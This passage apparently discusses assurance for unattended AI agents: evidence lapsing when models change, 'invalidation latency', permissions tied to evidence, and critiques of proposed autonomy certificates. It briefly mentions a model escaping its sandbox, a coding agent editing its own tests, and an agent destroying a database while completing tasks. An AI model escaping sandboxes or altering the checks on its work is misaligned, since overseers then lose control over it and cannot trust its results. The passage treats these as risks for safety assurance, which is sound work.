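A new model causes the most trouble because models change so often. If the company replaces the agent's model every two months, each model completes about 6,000 runs, and 6,000 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. The company would never reach 30,000 runs with one model in ordinary use.

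The access claim holds up better. People tested the sandbox by taking the agent's place, so most of the evidence for this claim doesn't depend on the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for machines such as robots. If an updated component still meets the agreed conditions for working with the rest of the system, engineers may only need to reassess that component. A more capable model might still find a way out of the sandbox that the testers missed, so they should have it try to escape before its first unattended night.

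The company also has to find out when something has changed. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) recommends a map of everything an agent relies on, including its models, prompts, tools, files, permissions and schedules, with checks at regular intervals and after any relevant change. But a provider can replace a model without changing its name, as Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*.

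Their system ties each piece of evidence to the configuration that produced it. When they switched an AI code auditor from one OpenAI model to another, the system discarded the evidence produced with the first model. If required evidence is missing, the result is "inconclusive", and the organisation's policy determines whether to block the code change or allow it as a recorded exception. For an unattended agent, blocking the change is the fail-closed option.

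The system needed at most 1.1 milliseconds to update one assessment after a policy change, and 1.62 seconds to update 1,000. These times don't include running the auditor again. Software can therefore determine almost immediately that a case has lapsed, but the company may need weeks to gather new evidence. The agent should have fewer permissions in the meantime.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time a system takes to recognise that earlier evidence no longer applies. Auditors can test it by deliberately making a change, such as altering one of the dependency agent's permissions at noon, and checking whether the 2 a.m. run still starts. If it does, the latency is more than 14 hours, and the agent works for at least one night without a valid case. Dykstra also warns that a coding agent may change the tests along with the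 code. The tests, logs and policy that support the case should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit them.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes making an agent's permissions depend directly on the evidence. The permissions shrink when evidence lapses and can expand again when new evidence arrives. Each change in permissions raises a version number, and the software that carries out actions rejects any action approved under an old number. In the dependency example, suppose the machine reviewer approves an update at 3 a.m. and the provider replaces the reviewer's model at 5 a.m. If the change reduces the agent's permissions, the update needs a new approval before anyone can merge it.

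Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading, so the results show that the software follows its rules there but not that it prevents harm elsewhere. Shajari acknowledges that writing down a requirement doesn't protect anyone if the system can't observe or enforce it. The design also can't respond to a change in something that nobody listed as supporting the evidence.

### Autonomy certificates

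An outside body could check some of this. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, arguing that the agent stays at or below a certain level. A government agency, non-profit or company would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew it if the agent's specifications or environment changed.

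The proposal usefully treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, doesn't rely on the developer's word, and ties the result to one configuration. But it barely addresses safety when nobody is present. An agent certified at level 4 asks its user to approve consequential actions. If nobody answers, the level doesn't determine whether the agent waits, gives up or finds another way. Feng and colleagues suggest that a level 3 autonomy case could strengthen a safety case because the agent will consult its user before acting, but that argument fails in an unattended session. They also allow the user to be another AI agent, so a certificate doesn't guarantee that a person is involved.

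At level 5 the user can only read logs and press an emergency off-switch. Because this is the highest level, a level 5 certificate doesn't rule out any degree of autonomy. The dependency agent would be at level 5 at night, and so would an agent that could delete customer records without asking. They differ in what they can reach, which is covered by the access claim, not the level.

The proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", measures how much help an agent needs to finish its tasks, but not whether it asks before doing something dangerous. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it completes enough of them. Otherwise, a standby user becomes gradually more involved until the agent succeeds. An agent could therefore reach level 5 even if it destroyed a database while completing every task. An agent that never asked for help and often failed might receive a lower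 level, although in practice it would act just as independently.

The method would be more useful for assurance cases if the evaluators recorded harm as well as success. They could run the same tasks with and without the standby user, using simulated tools, and compare the rates of harm. They could then directly estimate how much harm the user prevents, which they can't do from 5,000 attended sessions. A certificate for unattended use could then include the rate of harm without a user and what the agent does when a request goes unanswered.
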